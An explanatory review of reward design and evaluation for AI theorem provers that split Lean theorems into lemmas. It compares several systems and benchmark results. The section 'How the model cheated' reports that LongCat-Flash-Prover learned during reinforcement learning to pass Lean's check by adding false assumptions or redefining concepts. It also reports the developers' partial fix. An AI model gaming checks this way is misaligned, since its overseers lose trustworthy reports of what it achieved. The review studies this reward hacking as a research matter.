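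In *Spark-Prover-X1*, Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2025) use the lemmas of unsolved theorems as training text rather than as problems for the model to prove. The team, at the Chinese AI company iFlytek, had generated more than 4 million formal statements, but existing provers solved only about half. For the rest, a language model wrote a plan and a list of `have` statements, each ending in `sorry`. Spark-Prover-X1 learned from these decompositions during pre-training, an early stage of training.

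These decompositions also leave the proof of the final goal as `sorry`, so Lean has no assembly proof to check and cannot confirm that the lemmas imply the theorem. A list containing only "2 divides n³ − n" would pass Lean's check as a decomposition of the theorem that 6 divides n³ − n. The team also reviewed the logic and strategy of each decomposition, but the model may still have learned from some that were not even locally correct.

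Training ended with a single round of GRPO on the hardest problems, with an outcome reward and a penalty for very long outputs. The 7B model, Spark-Prover-X1-7B, solved 27 PutnamBench problems with 32 attempts per problem, compared with 22 for DeepSeek's 671B model. With 512 attempts, it solved 55. On miniF2F, it scored 75.0% with 32 attempts, below Goedel-Prover-V2-8B's 84.6%.

It is unclear how much the decompositions contributed. The model also learned from proofs written by the DeepSeek and Goedel provers, and from many other kinds of data, including predictions of how each tactic changes the proof state. Zhou, Lei and colleagues do not report results for a version trained without the decompositions.

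### Rewarding tactics that Lean accepts

Lean can also give feedback on an unfinished proof by reporting where the first error occurs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses these reports to score individual tactics. Every tactic in a successful proof gets a score of 1. Tactics in a failed proof all get negative scores, with −0.05 for each one before the first error and −0.1 for each one from the error onward.

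These scores supplement the usual GRPO score for the whole proof. At the first token of each tactic, the total is

whole-proof score + (tactic score − share of the group's proofs that succeeded).

All other tokens get only the whole-proof score. Kim and Yun sampled four proofs per theorem. If one of the four succeeds, the totals are:

| Position of the tactic | Tactic score | Total at its first token |
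|---|---|---|
| In the successful proof | 1 | +2.48 |
| In a failed proof, before the first error | −0.05 | −0.88 |
| In a failed proof, at or after the first error | −0.1 | −0.93 |

Most of the training signal still comes from whether the proof succeeded. But when all four proofs in a group fail, the tactic scores distinguish accepted steps from the rest, whereas ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from the group.

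Kim and Yun trained two 7B models on 10,000 theorems. Neither model wrote any reasoning before its Lean code. The scores below are for 64 attempts per problem on the miniF2F test set and on the 186 test problems of ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics:

| Reward used in training | STP, miniF2F | STP, ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, miniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
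| No reinforcement learning | 56.7% | 19.1% | 57.2% | 17.7% |
| Finished proof only | 57.9% | 19.0% | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% | 57.8% | 17.6% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% | 57.8% | 18.5% |

Adding tactic scores to the reward for finished proofs raised STP's score on miniF2F by 1.3 percentage points, or about three problems, but did not improve its score on ProofNet. The other model solved about one more problem on miniF2F and two more on ProofNet. These differences are small compared with the variation between repeated evaluations, which had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points for these models.

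Another of Kim and Yun's tests casts doubt on whether the gain came from Lean's feedback on individual tactics. They gave every tactic in a failed proof a score of −0.1, whether Lean had accepted or rejected it. STP still scored 58.7% on miniF2F, about one problem fewer than with the full method, and 18.1% on ProofNet, about two problems fewer. Much of the miniF2F gain may therefore have come from putting extra weight on the first token of each tactic.

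Applying the tactic score only to the first token also limits what the model can learn about lemmas. In a `have` step, that token is the word `have`, so the score more directly affects how often the model states a lemma than which lemma it states. Kim and Yun tried applying the score to every token in the tactic, including the lemma's statement, but STP then proved only 57.8% of miniF2F problems.

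Even a perfect record of accepted tactics would not show which ones were useful. Kim and Yun give an example from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the same problem that Delta Prover split into 83 lemmas. The problem concerns a function f from the integers to the integers that satisfies

f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b))

for all integers a and b. The task includes showing that f is either zero everywhere or has the form f(z) = 2z + c. The trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers for a and b, simplified the resulting equations, and called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic with integers. Lean accepted the substitutions and reported the first error at `omega`.

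The nine equations are true, but they cannot prove the result. A function could equal 2z everywhere except at z = 1,000 and still satisfy all nine, because none of them involves that value. The scoring rule gives the larger penalty to `omega`, although the proof had gone wrong much earlier.

An accepted step can even turn a provable goal into an impossible one. Suppose a prover starts on the n³ − n theorem with this tactic:

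```lean
theorem six_dvd (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := by
  refine dvd_trans (by norm_num : (6 : ℤ) ∣ 12) ?_
  -- the remaining goal is 12 ∣ n ^ 3 - n
```

Lean accepts the step because anything divisible by 12 is also divisible by 6. But the new goal is false at n = 2, so no continuation from it can succeed, yet the step would get the smaller penalty.

Kim and Yun motivate their scores with an idealised model in which the chance of finishing a proof does not fall before the first error. They do not claim that this model guarantees good training, and in this example the chance falls to zero without any error. A reward could detect this only if it used an estimate of whether the prover can prove the remaining goal, or a counterexample showing that the goal is false.

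## Rewarding the sketch itself

A model rewarded only for finished proofs rarely gets any reward on hard theorems. Developers can instead score the sketch before any prover works on its lemmas. Such a score takes little compute, but it is only a guess about whether the prover can prove the lemmas.

Three recent systems use scores of this kind. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese company Meituan accepts any sketch that compiles and leaves the theorem unchanged. In *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), ByteDance also has a language model judge the lemmas. Li and colleagues' code-verification system, Goedel-Code-Prover, tests the lemmas on random inputs and counts their operators.

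These scores differ in which faults of a sketch they can detect:

| Fault | LongCat-Flash-Prover | Seed-Prover 1.5 | Goedel-Code-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly proof does not check | Lean rejects it | Lean rejects it | Lean rejects it |
| False lemma | No check | A model looks for errors | Random tests look for counterexamples |
| Lemma restates the theorem | No check | A model looks for restatements | No reward, unless the restatement has fewer operators |
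| Lemma too hard | No check | A model judges the difficulty | The operator count stands in for difficulty |

### Sketches that compile

LongCat-Flash-Prover has 560 billion parameters, of which it uses about 27 billion at a time. It can translate informal problems into Lean, write sketches and write proofs. To collect training data, Wang and colleagues first had a model attempt a whole proof of each theorem, and asked for a sketch only if that failed. They kept a sketch if it passed two checks:

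- Lean found nothing missing or wrong except the lemma proofs.
- The theorem was still the one in the original problem.

The prover then worked on the lemmas.

One of their sketches resembles the n³ − n example. The theorem, from the 1969 Putnam competition, is that if 24 divides n + 1, then 24 divides the sum of the divisors of n. Two lemmas give the remainders when n is divided by 3 and by 8. Two more use these remainders to show that 3 and 8 each divide the sum. The assembly proof then concludes that 24 divides the sum, because the least common multiple of 3 and 8 is 24.

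This is a good sketch, but the two checks would also accept one with a false lemma or a restatement of the theorem.

Wang and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a model on sketching, alongside translation and proving. The rewards come from automatic checks, with no separate formula for the quality of a sketch. Rewards like these can teach a model to write sketches that compile, which is useful because fewer than half of the prompted sketches in Tao and Xu's experiment did. But they don't favor lemmas that the prover can prove over lemmas that it can't.

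The system's safeguards suggest that the trained model still proposes restatements. At test time it can split lemmas into further lemmas, but the developers forbid another sketch at a depth of 12 or after an unbranched chain of five, which they say stops the model from rewriting the same problem in different forms. In the prompt, they also tell the model to give up on a goal that keeps coming back in new algebraic forms, and never to introduce false lemmas. They do not report how often either problem occurred.

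Sketching did help the finished model. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of using it, with a nominal budget of 32 attempts per problem:

| Benchmark | Whole proofs | Whole proofs with Lean feedback | Sketches with Lean feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F test | 84.4% | 90.2% | 93.9% |
| ProverBench | 49.9% | 57.9% | 66.5% |
| ProofNet test | 19.9% | 36.1% | 47.3% |
| MathOlympiadBench | 16.9% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
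| PutnamBench | 4.9% | 10.4% | 28.9% |

The model can use Lean feedback to repair its whole proofs, so this is a fairer baseline than many studies use. Sketching nearly tripled the score on PutnamBench but added only 3.7 points on miniF2F, which fits the earlier finding that splitting helps most on hard theorems. But the budgets may not match. For whole proofs, the 32 is the number of parallel attempts multiplied by the average number of tool calls, while for sketches it is a limit on total attempts, and it is unclear whether that limit includes writing the sketches.

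Further splitting helped too. A tree search in which the model also judges whether each goal can be proved raised the PutnamBench score from 31.7% to 41.5%, with a larger budget of 118.

These results all come from the same trained model, so like the experiments with prompted systems, they show what sketching adds at test time. Wang and colleagues do not report a version trained without the sketching task, so it is unknown how much the reward for sketches contributed.

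### How the model cheated

Even a reward based on Lean's own check can have loopholes. Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that passed jumped because the model had learned to make invalid proofs pass. The reward required only that the file compile and contain the right theorem, so the model could change everything else in the file. For example, it added false assumptions or redefined the concepts in the theorem. Wang and colleagues identified nine kinds of cheating.

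They then wrote a program that compares the structure of the whole file with the original problem, added it to the reward, and restarted training from step 80. To see what had changed, they had both versions of the model write proofs for 1,024 training cases:

| Proofs that pass | Original reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's check | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Lean's check, with the theorem unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
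| Both of these and the new structural check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The model trained on the original reward does much better under the old checks but much worse under the new one. The repair reduced the cheating but did not end it, since 203 of the 702 proofs from the repaired run that passed the old checks failed the new one.

These were finished proofs rather than sketches, but such loopholes are harder to close when a model writes lemmas. If a model only proves a fixed theorem, the developers can stop it from editing the rest of the file. A model that proposes lemmas has to add statements, so the check must distinguish a helpful lemma from an addition that changes what the theorem means.

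### A model as judge

ByteDance's sketch model starts from a formal theorem and a proof in ordinary language, which another model has written. It turns the two into a Lean sketch. The training algorithm is VAPO, a relative of PPO, and the reward has only two values:

- **+1** if the sketch has at least three lemmas, Lean's score for its structure is at least 0, and its judged quality is at least 0.7
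- **−1** otherwise

The judging has two stages. First, the model that writes informal proofs checks each lemma for counterexamples and missing assumptions. The prompt includes a warning about the values Lean gives to undefined expressions. For example, 1/0 equals 0 in Lean, which makes some familiar facts false unless the statement excludes zero. One false lemma is enough to reject the sketch. *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports that disproving lemmas in ordinary language took fewer resources than using a formal prover.

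In the second stage, a model compares the sketch with the informal proof. It rejects the sketch if the two use contradictory strategies, or if any lemma is trivial, circular or missing an assumption. It also rejects "proof by delegation", in which the assembly proof just calls a lemma with the same conclusion as the theorem. LEAP's reviewer looks for similar faults during proof search, while ByteDance uses the verdict to train the decomposer.

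If the sketch passes, the judge gives it two marks out of 10. The first, alignment, is for how closely the lemmas match an ideal breakdown of the problem, and the second, value, is for how much they simplify the search for a proof. The quality is then

(0.4 × alignment + 0.6 × value) × (lemmas used ÷ valid lemmas proposed).

Suppose a sketch with five lemmas gets 8 for alignment and 7 for value. If the assembly proof uses all five lemmas, the quality is 7.4 out of 10. If it uses only four, the quality drops to 5.9. The threshold of 0.7 presumably means 7 out of 10, so one unused lemma would change the reward from +1 to −1, which discourages padding a sketch with irrelevant lemmas.

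ByteDance's sample sketch is for a 1999 Putnam problem, which asks for a proof that a polynomial p that is never negative is a sum of squares of polynomials. It has five lemmas:

1. The claim holds if p is zero everywhere.
2. Otherwise p = h²q, where q is positive everywhere.
3. Any polynomial that is positive everywhere is a sum of two squares.
4. If q is a sum of two squares, then so is h²q.
5. A sum of two squares has the form that the theorem asks for.

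Most of the difficulty is in the second and third lemmas, and both are clearly easier than the theorem. The other three are routine, so the minimum of three lemmas does not guarantee three useful ones.

The same minimum would penalise some good sketches. The sketch that proves 6 divides n³ − n from divisibility by 2 and by 3 has only two lemmas, so it would earn −1. Adding the factorisation n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1) as a third lemma might not help, because Lean's `ring` tactic proves it in one step and the judge's prompt gives `ring` as an example of what makes a lemma trivial.

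A binary reward also discards information. A sketch with a quality of 0.69 gets the same −1 as one with a false lemma, and a sketch that barely passes gets the same +1 as an excellent one.

A more basic problem is that the reward never depends on whether the prover succeeds. Training moves the sketch model towards sketches the judge approves, which helps only as far as the judge is right. In Bodla and Yang's experiments, a search guided only by a critic did slightly worse than sampling whole proofs. ByteDance's judge is probably better, since it follows detailed instructions and can compare the sketch with an informal proof. But *Seed-Prover 1.5* doesn't report the judge's error rate or whether the sketch model learned to exploit the judge.

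### The full system and the prover alone

ByteDance tested the prover alone and as part of the full system. FATE-H and FATE-X are sets of 100 problems each, at roughly graduate and doctoral level:

| | PutnamBench | FATE-H | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover alone | 359 of 660 (54.4%) | 57% | 10% |
| Full system | 580 of 660 (87.9%) | 80% | 33% |

The full system solved 221 more PutnamBench problems, but the trained sketch model is only one of the differences:

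- A separate model, trained to write proofs in ordinary language, gives the sketch model a plan to follow.
- The prover can disprove a lemma as well as prove it, and the sketch model then revises the sketch.
- If a lemma remains unproved, the system writes a new informal proof and a new sketch for it, up to four levels deep.
- If the search still fails, the system starts again with the lemmas it has already proved, which extends the maximum depth to eight.
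- The full system had a budget of 10 days on an Nvidia H20 chip per problem. The prover alone had eight attempts of up to eight rounds each.

The search solved steadily more problems each time its compute budget was multiplied, and it was still solving new ones in its 53rd hour.

ByteDance could have isolated the effect of training the sketch model by replacing it with the same model before reinforcement learning, or with a prompted general-purpose model. *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports neither test. The 221 problems are therefore good evidence for the system as a whole but very weak evidence that the reward for sketches worked.

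Prompted systems have matched Seed-Prover 1.5 on at least one set of problems. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, as did the better version of MechMath, and LEAP solved all 12. A system can therefore reach this level without a trained sketch model. However, MechMath and LEAP used a newer general-purpose model, so the comparison does not show that ByteDance's training was useless.

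### Goedel-Code-Prover's score

Li and colleagues score decompositions without a judge. They multiply a pass-or-fail check, called the validity gate, by a measure of how much simpler the lemmas are than the theorem.

For a theorem G and lemmas L₁, …, Lₖ, the validity gate v is 1 if the decomposition meets three conditions, and 0 otherwise:

- Lean accepts the assembly proof.
- The assembly proof uses every lemma.
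- Random testing, with up to 1,000 trials per lemma, finds no counterexample.

The measure of simplicity is the operator count d. It includes logical operators, such as "for all", "and" and "equals", and program operators, such as addition or taking the length of a list. It leaves out variables and type annotations. Li and colleagues combine the counts for the lemmas into a single number,

D = T × ln(exp(d(L₁)/T) + … + exp(d(Lₖ)/T)),

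which is a smoothed version of the largest count. T sets the amount of smoothing. The score is

S = v × max(1 − D/d(G), 0).

Their example is a program that takes a list in which one number appears once and all the others appear twice, and returns the number that appears once. The theorem that the program is correct has d = 18. One lemma, with d = 7, states that filtering the list for the unique number leaves a single entry. The other, with d = 8, states that filtering for any other number leaves two.

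Li and colleagues do not give a value for T. With T = 1, D = ln(e⁷ + e⁸) ≈ 8.31, so a valid decomposition scores 1 − 8.31/18 ≈ 0.54. With T = 10, the same decomposition would score about 0.20, because a larger T increases the penalty for every additional lemma.

The smoothing gives credit for partial progress. Suppose two lemmas both have a count of 8, and the model reduces one count to 4. The maximum is still 8, so a score based on the maximum would not change. With T = 1, the smoothed score rises from 0.52 to 0.55.

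The score also prevents some tricks that inflate other rewards. Extra lemmas can only increase D, so trivial ones never raise the score. A lemma identical to the theorem makes D at least d(G), which reduces the score to 0.

At test time, the system splits the open goal with the most operators, then the next, until it runs out of budget or would have more than 32 open lemmas. According to the project's web page, *Goedel-Code-Prover Hierarchical Proof Search for Open State-of-the-Art Code Verification*, the model proposes several decompositions of each goal in parallel, and the system expands the highest-scoring one. The page also shows the example's proof tree, in which two lemmas much like those above depend on four smaller ones. The complete proof has more than 130 lines.

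### How an operator count can mislead

The number of operators in a statement is a rough guide to how hard it is to prove. The theorem that 6 divides n³ − n has three operators: the divisibility sign, the power and the minus sign. The lemmas that 2 and 3 divide n³ − n each have the same three. With T = 1, D is about 3.7, which is more than the theorem's 3, so this sensible decomposition scores 0.

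A more helpful lemma can even have a higher count. The statement that 3 divides (n − 1)n(n + 1) has five operators, but it is easier to prove than the original form because it shows the three consecutive factors. The count can also understate difficulty. Fermat's Last Theorem takes fewer than 20 operators to state, but its proof is very long.

Li and colleagues tested this limitation on 32 theorems for which people had already written lemmas. They took 22 from CSLib, a Lean library for computer science, and 10 from Mathlib:

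| Kind of theorem | Theorems | Decompositions that score above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A program meets its specification | 14 | 9 |
| Safety of type systems | 3 | 0 |
| Other structural results in computer science | 5 | 0 |
| Pure mathematics | 10 | 0 |

For example, the human decomposition of the theorem that merge sort returns a sorted list scored 0.50. The decompositions of Lagrange's theorem and Hensel's lemma scored 0. Li and colleagues conclude that the score suits program correctness but is not a general measure of decomposition quality. A specification often expands into many operators, while a useful lemma about the program concerns only one of its properties. Most mathematical lemmas don't shorten the statement in this way.

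Even among the 14 program theorems, 5 human decompositions scored 0. For those 5, a model trained on this reward would get no credit for proposing the same lemmas as the human experts.

In support of the score, Li and colleagues report that it separates the Verina problems their system proved from those it did not, with an AUROC of 0.903. This means that a randomly chosen proved problem has a better score than a randomly chosen unproved one about 90% of the time.

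However, this figure uses an unnormalised score, apparently without the division by d(G), and it compares different problems. A short theorem tends to have short lemmas, and it may be easy to prove however the model splits it. A more useful test of the score as a reward would compare several decompositions of the same theorem and check whether the prover does better with the highest-scoring one.

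### Training the decomposer and prover together

Goedel-Code-Prover is a single 8-billion-parameter model that acts as both decomposer and prover. Before reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 281,000 examples of decomposition and 151,000 of proving, all generated with the general-purpose models GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash. They kept a decomposition only if its assembly proof was valid and its score was above 0, so the score already shaped the model at this stage.

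Reinforcement learning then ran for 100 steps. At each step, the model wrote eight decompositions for each of 64 theorems, and GRPO used S as the reward. This stage had no separate reward for proving, because the decomposition score would have outweighed it. Instead, the model kept learning to prove by imitating successful proofs. It tried each lemma first, and if it failed, a stronger model tried. New lemmas were added to the training problems.

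The final model proved 68.8% of the tasks in Verina. On two other sets of Lean verification tasks, Clever and AlgoVeri, it proved 54.0% and 62.3%. Across all 427 tasks it proved 62.0%, compared with 23.8% for the best whole-proof or step-by-step baseline, though the budgets were not equal. On Verina it proved 130 specifications and disproved another 23. That is a high score for such a small open model, though Harmonic's Aristotle had already proved 160 and disproved 23.

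### What the rejection rates measure

The earlier sections gave two rejection rates for this system:

| Rate | Verina | AlgoVeri | Clever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition steps with an invalid assembly proof | 59.4% | 52.8% | 44.9% |
| Runs with a lemma that fails random testing | 46.4% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

These figures apply to the trained 8B model rather than to a prompted one. Li and colleagues do not name the model beside them, but the figures describe their own system's 32 parallel runs per problem.

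The two rates can't be added because they are percentages of different things. For Verina, the sum would be 105.8%, more than all decompositions. The rate for assembly proofs is a percentage of single decomposition steps, counted only in runs that survived random testing. The rate for random testing is a percentage of whole runs, each with up to 128 steps, and a run is rejected if testing finds one false lemma anywhere in it. The share of rejected runs can therefore be high even when few steps contain a false lemma. If 1% of steps contained a detectable false lemma, about 45% of runs with 60 steps would have at least one.

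More discouragingly, the assembly proof still fails in about half of the trained model's decompositions, even though the reward is 0 whenever this happens. Without the same figure for the model before reinforcement learning, we can't tell whether the reward reduced these failures.

### Swapping the decomposer and the prover

Li and colleagues also replaced each half of the system with a prompted model and ran the combinations on Verina:

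| Decomposer | Prover | Tasks proved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini-3-Flash | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Pro, prompted | Gemini-3-Flash | 54.4% |
| Trained 8B model | Gemini-3-Flash | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Pro, prompted | Trained 8B model | 59.2% |
| Trained 8B model | Trained 8B model | 68.8% |

The largest gain, 34.8 points, came from adding a prompted decomposer. An earlier version of the paper reported a score of 26.4% without decomposition, which would make the gain 28 points. As in the comparison with GPT-OSS-120B, the gain can't all be credited to decomposition, because the search also used Lean's error messages and made more attempts.

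The second and third rows use the same prover and differ only in the decomposer, a kind of test that ProD-RL and the DeepSeek and ByteDance provers lacked. With the trained decomposer, the prover solved 3.8 percentage points more tasks than with GPT-5.2-Pro, or about seven out of 189. This small difference could be partly due to chance, but it is impressive that an 8-billion-parameter model matched a much more powerful one.

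With the trained prover, the trained decomposer's advantage grew to 9.6 points, or about 18 tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that the prover and decomposer had adapted to each other. This is plausible because the prover practised on lemmas that the decomposer had proposed. A decomposition that suits one prover may therefore be less useful to another, as expected from the earlier discussion of a decomposition's value.

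The swap test compares the trained decomposer with a different model, not with itself before training. The decomposer also learned from GPT-5.2's examples, filtered by score, so its advantage could come entirely from imitating the best of those examples rather than from reinforcement learning.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing the full model with the version that had only supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning added between 1.1 and 3.2 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. On Verina, the biggest of the three sets, even a 3.2-point gain would be only about six tasks. The comparison is based on one run, and they do not claim the difference is statistically significant.

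The gain may have come from better proving rather than better decomposition, because during reinforcement learning the model was also trained to imitate more proofs, including some from a stronger model. In that case, the decomposition reward would have contributed even less than 1.1 to 3.2 points.

Training did change the lemmas. Li and colleagues report that it lowered the average unnormalised score (lower is better) from 282 to 185 on Verina, from 437 to 329 on Clever and from 271 to 196 on AlgoVeri, drops of 25% to 34%. These figures seem to cover training as a whole, so some of the change probably came from fine-tuning. They show that the model learned to write lemmas with fewer operators, which is what the reward measures, but not that those lemmas were easier for the prover to prove.

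The small gain has several possible explanations. Fine-tuning had already used the score to select examples, so the model had less left to learn from the reward. The reinforcement learning was also short, with about 51,000 sampled decompositions compared with 281,000 in the fine-tuning data. Finally, the search ranks decompositions by the same score, so it may already have been selecting the simpler ones the reward encourages. A longer run might have achieved more, or it might have taught the model to reduce the operator count in ways that don't help the prover.

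Li and colleagues could separate these possibilities by extending the swap test. They would give the same fine-tuned prover lemmas that the decomposer produced before and after reinforcement learning, and keep the search budget the same.

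## Proving agents that choose their own lemmas

A proving agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as Lean, Python and a search engine for Mathlib. At each turn the model can state a lemma, look for a library theorem, test a case or attempt the whole theorem, and the result goes back into its prompt. The agent has no separate decomposition stage, so it may never produce a complete sketch that the developers could check or reward.

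On the theorem that 6 divides n³ − n, a run might go like this:

1. The agent tries a direct proof, and Lean rejects it.
2. The agent considers the lemma that 4 divides n³ − n, tests a few values in Python, and drops the lemma because it fails at n = 2.
3. It proves that 2 divides n³ − n.
4. It searches Mathlib and finds `IsCoprime.mul_dvd`.
5. It proves that 3 divides n³ − n.
6. It derives the theorem from the two lemmas.

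Here the agent chose its second lemma after proving the first, whereas Hilbert needs a sketch that compiles before it works on any lemma. The agent can change its plan without throwing away finished proofs, but the assembly proof isn't checked early. If the agent had spent its first ten turns proving facts about divisibility by 2, Lean would have accepted all of them, even though they could never be enough to prove the theorem.

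### Seed-Prover 1.5's agent

*Seed-Prover 1.5* describes an agent of this kind, which ByteDance trained as the prover in its system. The agent sends Lean one lemma at a time. If Lean accepts the lemma, the system caches it, and later proofs can use it without the agent writing it out again. If a proof needs five lemmas of 1,000 tokens each, an agent that resubmits the whole file after adding each lemma writes 15,000 tokens, even if Lean accepts everything the first time, while an agent with caching writes 5,000.

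Each round can include up to 28 tool calls and 64,000 tokens. If the agent reaches either limit, it can summarise what it has tried and start a new round from the summary. ByteDance's main test allowed eight attempts of up to eight rounds each, or up to 1,792 tool calls per problem, so the results are not comparable with those of a model that writes eight whole proofs.

The team first fine-tuned the model on synthetic examples of tool use and then trained it with VAPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm also used for the sketch model. The reward was +1 if Lean accepted a complete proof and −1 otherwise, with no separate reward for individual lemmas. The training problems came from public datasets and from textbooks that ByteDance had translated into Lean. ByteDance excluded problems that the fine-tuned model solved more than three times in a trial and problems it could not solve with any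 kind of prompt. Some training prompts also contained a proof sketch in ordinary language or a summary of earlier failures.

Over more than 1,000 training steps, the agent solved more problems and used its tools less:

| Measure | Start of training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training problems | about 50% | nearly 90% |
| Tool calls per attempt | about 15 | about 10 |
| Tokens per attempt | about 28,000 | about 17,000 |

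Accuracy also rose on 200 PutnamBench problems that ByteDance used to monitor progress, so the agent was not just memorising its training problems.

Working alone, the finished agent solved 28 more PutnamBench problems, 22 more FATE-H problems and one more FATE-X problem than the medium setting of the original Seed-Prover. It also used much less computation than that setting, which worked separately on unproved lemmas and took 18 days per problem on an Nvidia H20 chip. A trained agent can therefore do some of the work of a scaffold. But this agent also had more training and new tools, and ByteDance still solved far more problems by adding its sketch model and a search.

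### Did the agent learn to decompose?

ByteDance interprets the fall in tool calls as a sign that the agent learned to use its tools more strategically. However, a higher success rate could produce the same fall by itself, because the agent stops as soon as Lean accepts the theorem, while a failed attempt continues until it reaches a limit. If successful attempts averaged 9 calls and failed ones 21 throughout training, the overall average would be 15 calls when half of the attempts succeed and 10.2 when 90% succeed. Similarly, average lengths of 14,000 tokens for successful attempts and 42,000 for failed ones would explain the fall from 28,000 to about 17,000.

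These averages are hypothetical, but ByteDance's data suggest that long attempts fail more often. The average reward for attempts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens was still negative late in training, so more than half of them failed.

The rise in accuracy may come from the agent learning to propose better lemmas, to write Lean with fewer errors, or to remember more of Mathlib. ByteDance has some evidence for the last. Later versions of the agent searched Mathlib less often and still solved more problems, which ByteDance attributes to the model having absorbed the search results during training.

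The reward could in principle teach the agent to choose lemmas. VAPO, like PPO, estimates how much better each part of an attempt turned out than expected. If the estimate is accurate, a lemma that makes the theorem easier gets more credit than a useless one in the same proof. But *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports no measure of lemma quality for the agent, so its results do not show whether this happened. The system caches every proved lemma, so a simple measure would be the share of cached lemmas that the final proof uses. A rise in that share during training would suggest that the agent was proving fewer unnecessary lemmas, although it could still be missing the best ones.

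### General models with Lean tools

Many agents use a general-purpose model without training it further on proofs. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a Lean user installed specialised provers from recent papers and found that none really helped. The provers could only prove single theorems, but the user also had to decide which theorems a theory needed, split them into lemmas and work out why a formalisation had failed. A general model can attempt all of these tasks.

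*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) traces this approach back to COPRA, which gave GPT-4 feedback from the proof assistant and a way to look up lemmas. Numina-Lean-Agent, a more recent example, adds an extended set of Lean tools to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Ax-Prover connects a general model to Lean through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between models and tools. With such tools, the model can retrieve the current goals and error messages as needed.

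Yao's own agent had access to Lean and Mathlib search. The test set contained 423 specifications from a verified programming benchmark, which asks for a program and a proof that the program is correct. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of the specifications with up to 50 model calls for each.

Yao then tested whether a more structured search would do better, using two designs in which one agent directs several others. In the first, the directing agent chooses which partial proof to continue. In the second, it chooses which agent's whole working context to continue, including everything that agent has already tried. The second design solved more specifications of intermediate difficulty and used fewer tokens, but the plain agent did better on the hardest ones.

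This result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that splitting helps most on hard theorems. One possible explanation is that a single agent working without interruption retains the reasons its earlier attempts failed, while an agent on a new branch may have to rediscover them. There were also few very hard problems, since the plain agent left only about 21 of the 423 unsolved. Yao's comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of decomposition, because the plain agent could propose lemmas too.

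### Two systems that keep a separate lemma stage

In *ShannonProver*, Ma, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found that a single agent was not enough for long cryptographic proofs. Their system uses EasyCrypt, a proof assistant in which users describe an attack on an encryption scheme as a small program called a game. A typical proof changes the game in steps and shows that each step barely affects the attacker's chance of winning. A good decomposition therefore needs the right intermediate games as well as the right lemmas.

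Ma and colleagues first gave an agent the scheme and the main theorem and let it work directly with EasyCrypt. It could complete proofs for simple textbook schemes, but it failed on proofs of the size that published standards require. It sometimes proved the same fact twice, worked at the wrong level of detail, or gave up.

One common mistake was replacing a procedure call with the procedure's code too early. EasyCrypt accepts this step and the goal changes, so the agent may treat it as progress. But any lemma about the call no longer matches the goal, and the agent may have to prove the same fact again from the code. As with the misleading tactics in Kim and Yun's study, the proof assistant can accept a step that isn't useful.

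ShannonProver separates the two jobs. A decomposer agent writes the intermediate games and lemmas and sends the lemmas to a lemma prover, several at a time. If a lemma fails, the prover returns feedback, and the decomposer can revise the lemma, split it or change the whole plan. The lemma prover also has two kinds of help:

- A program works out which known lemmas apply to the current goal and fills in their arguments.
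- An orchestrator, which is ordinary software rather than a model, starts new agents on other branches when one gets stuck and records dead ends so that no agent repeats them.

ShannonProver completed a proof for the MEE-CBC encryption scheme in 2 hours, while experts had needed a few person-weeks. It completed one for ChaCha20-Poly1305 in about 5 hours, compared with a rough estimate of a few person-months for experts. A human still has to write the specification. These times don't isolate the decomposer's contribution, because the full system also had better information about each goal and a parallel search.

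Harmonic's Aristotle also proposes lemmas in a separate part of the system, but it uses a trained prover to search for their Lean proofs. Its near-perfect result on Verina, described earlier, is for the whole system, so it does not show whether the lemmas or the prover mattered more. Even with the lemma stage, Aristotle still had difficulty with long proofs, as its failures on *CAM-Bench* showed.

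### Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest test of untrained decomposition so far is a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive integers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents completed the proof in 11 days in August 2026. They used a general-purpose research model and wrote about 6 billion output tokens. The final proof contains about 29,500 intermediate theorems, so the agents wrote an average of roughly 200,000 output tokens per theorem.

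Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me. *Prove2Me* (2026) presents this platform as a way for many people's AI agents to work on the same formalisation. The platform stores the theorem statements in a shared graph, which links each statement to the smaller ones that agents have split it into. Any agent can split a statement, and the others can see which pieces are ready to prove. The platform also stores a plain-language description of each theorem so that agents can find and reuse earlier results.

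The agents ran into the same kinds of bad lemma as the prompted systems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and this caught several false ones early. Agents also had to correct each other's estimates of difficulty. One estimated that a lemma would take a few days, but another noticed that the proof needed Ribet's level-lowering theorem, which the project expected to take months. The lemma was too hard because it proved more than the theorem needed. There was a shortcut for the particular curve that Fermat's theorem requires, but not for the more general lemma that the agents had written.

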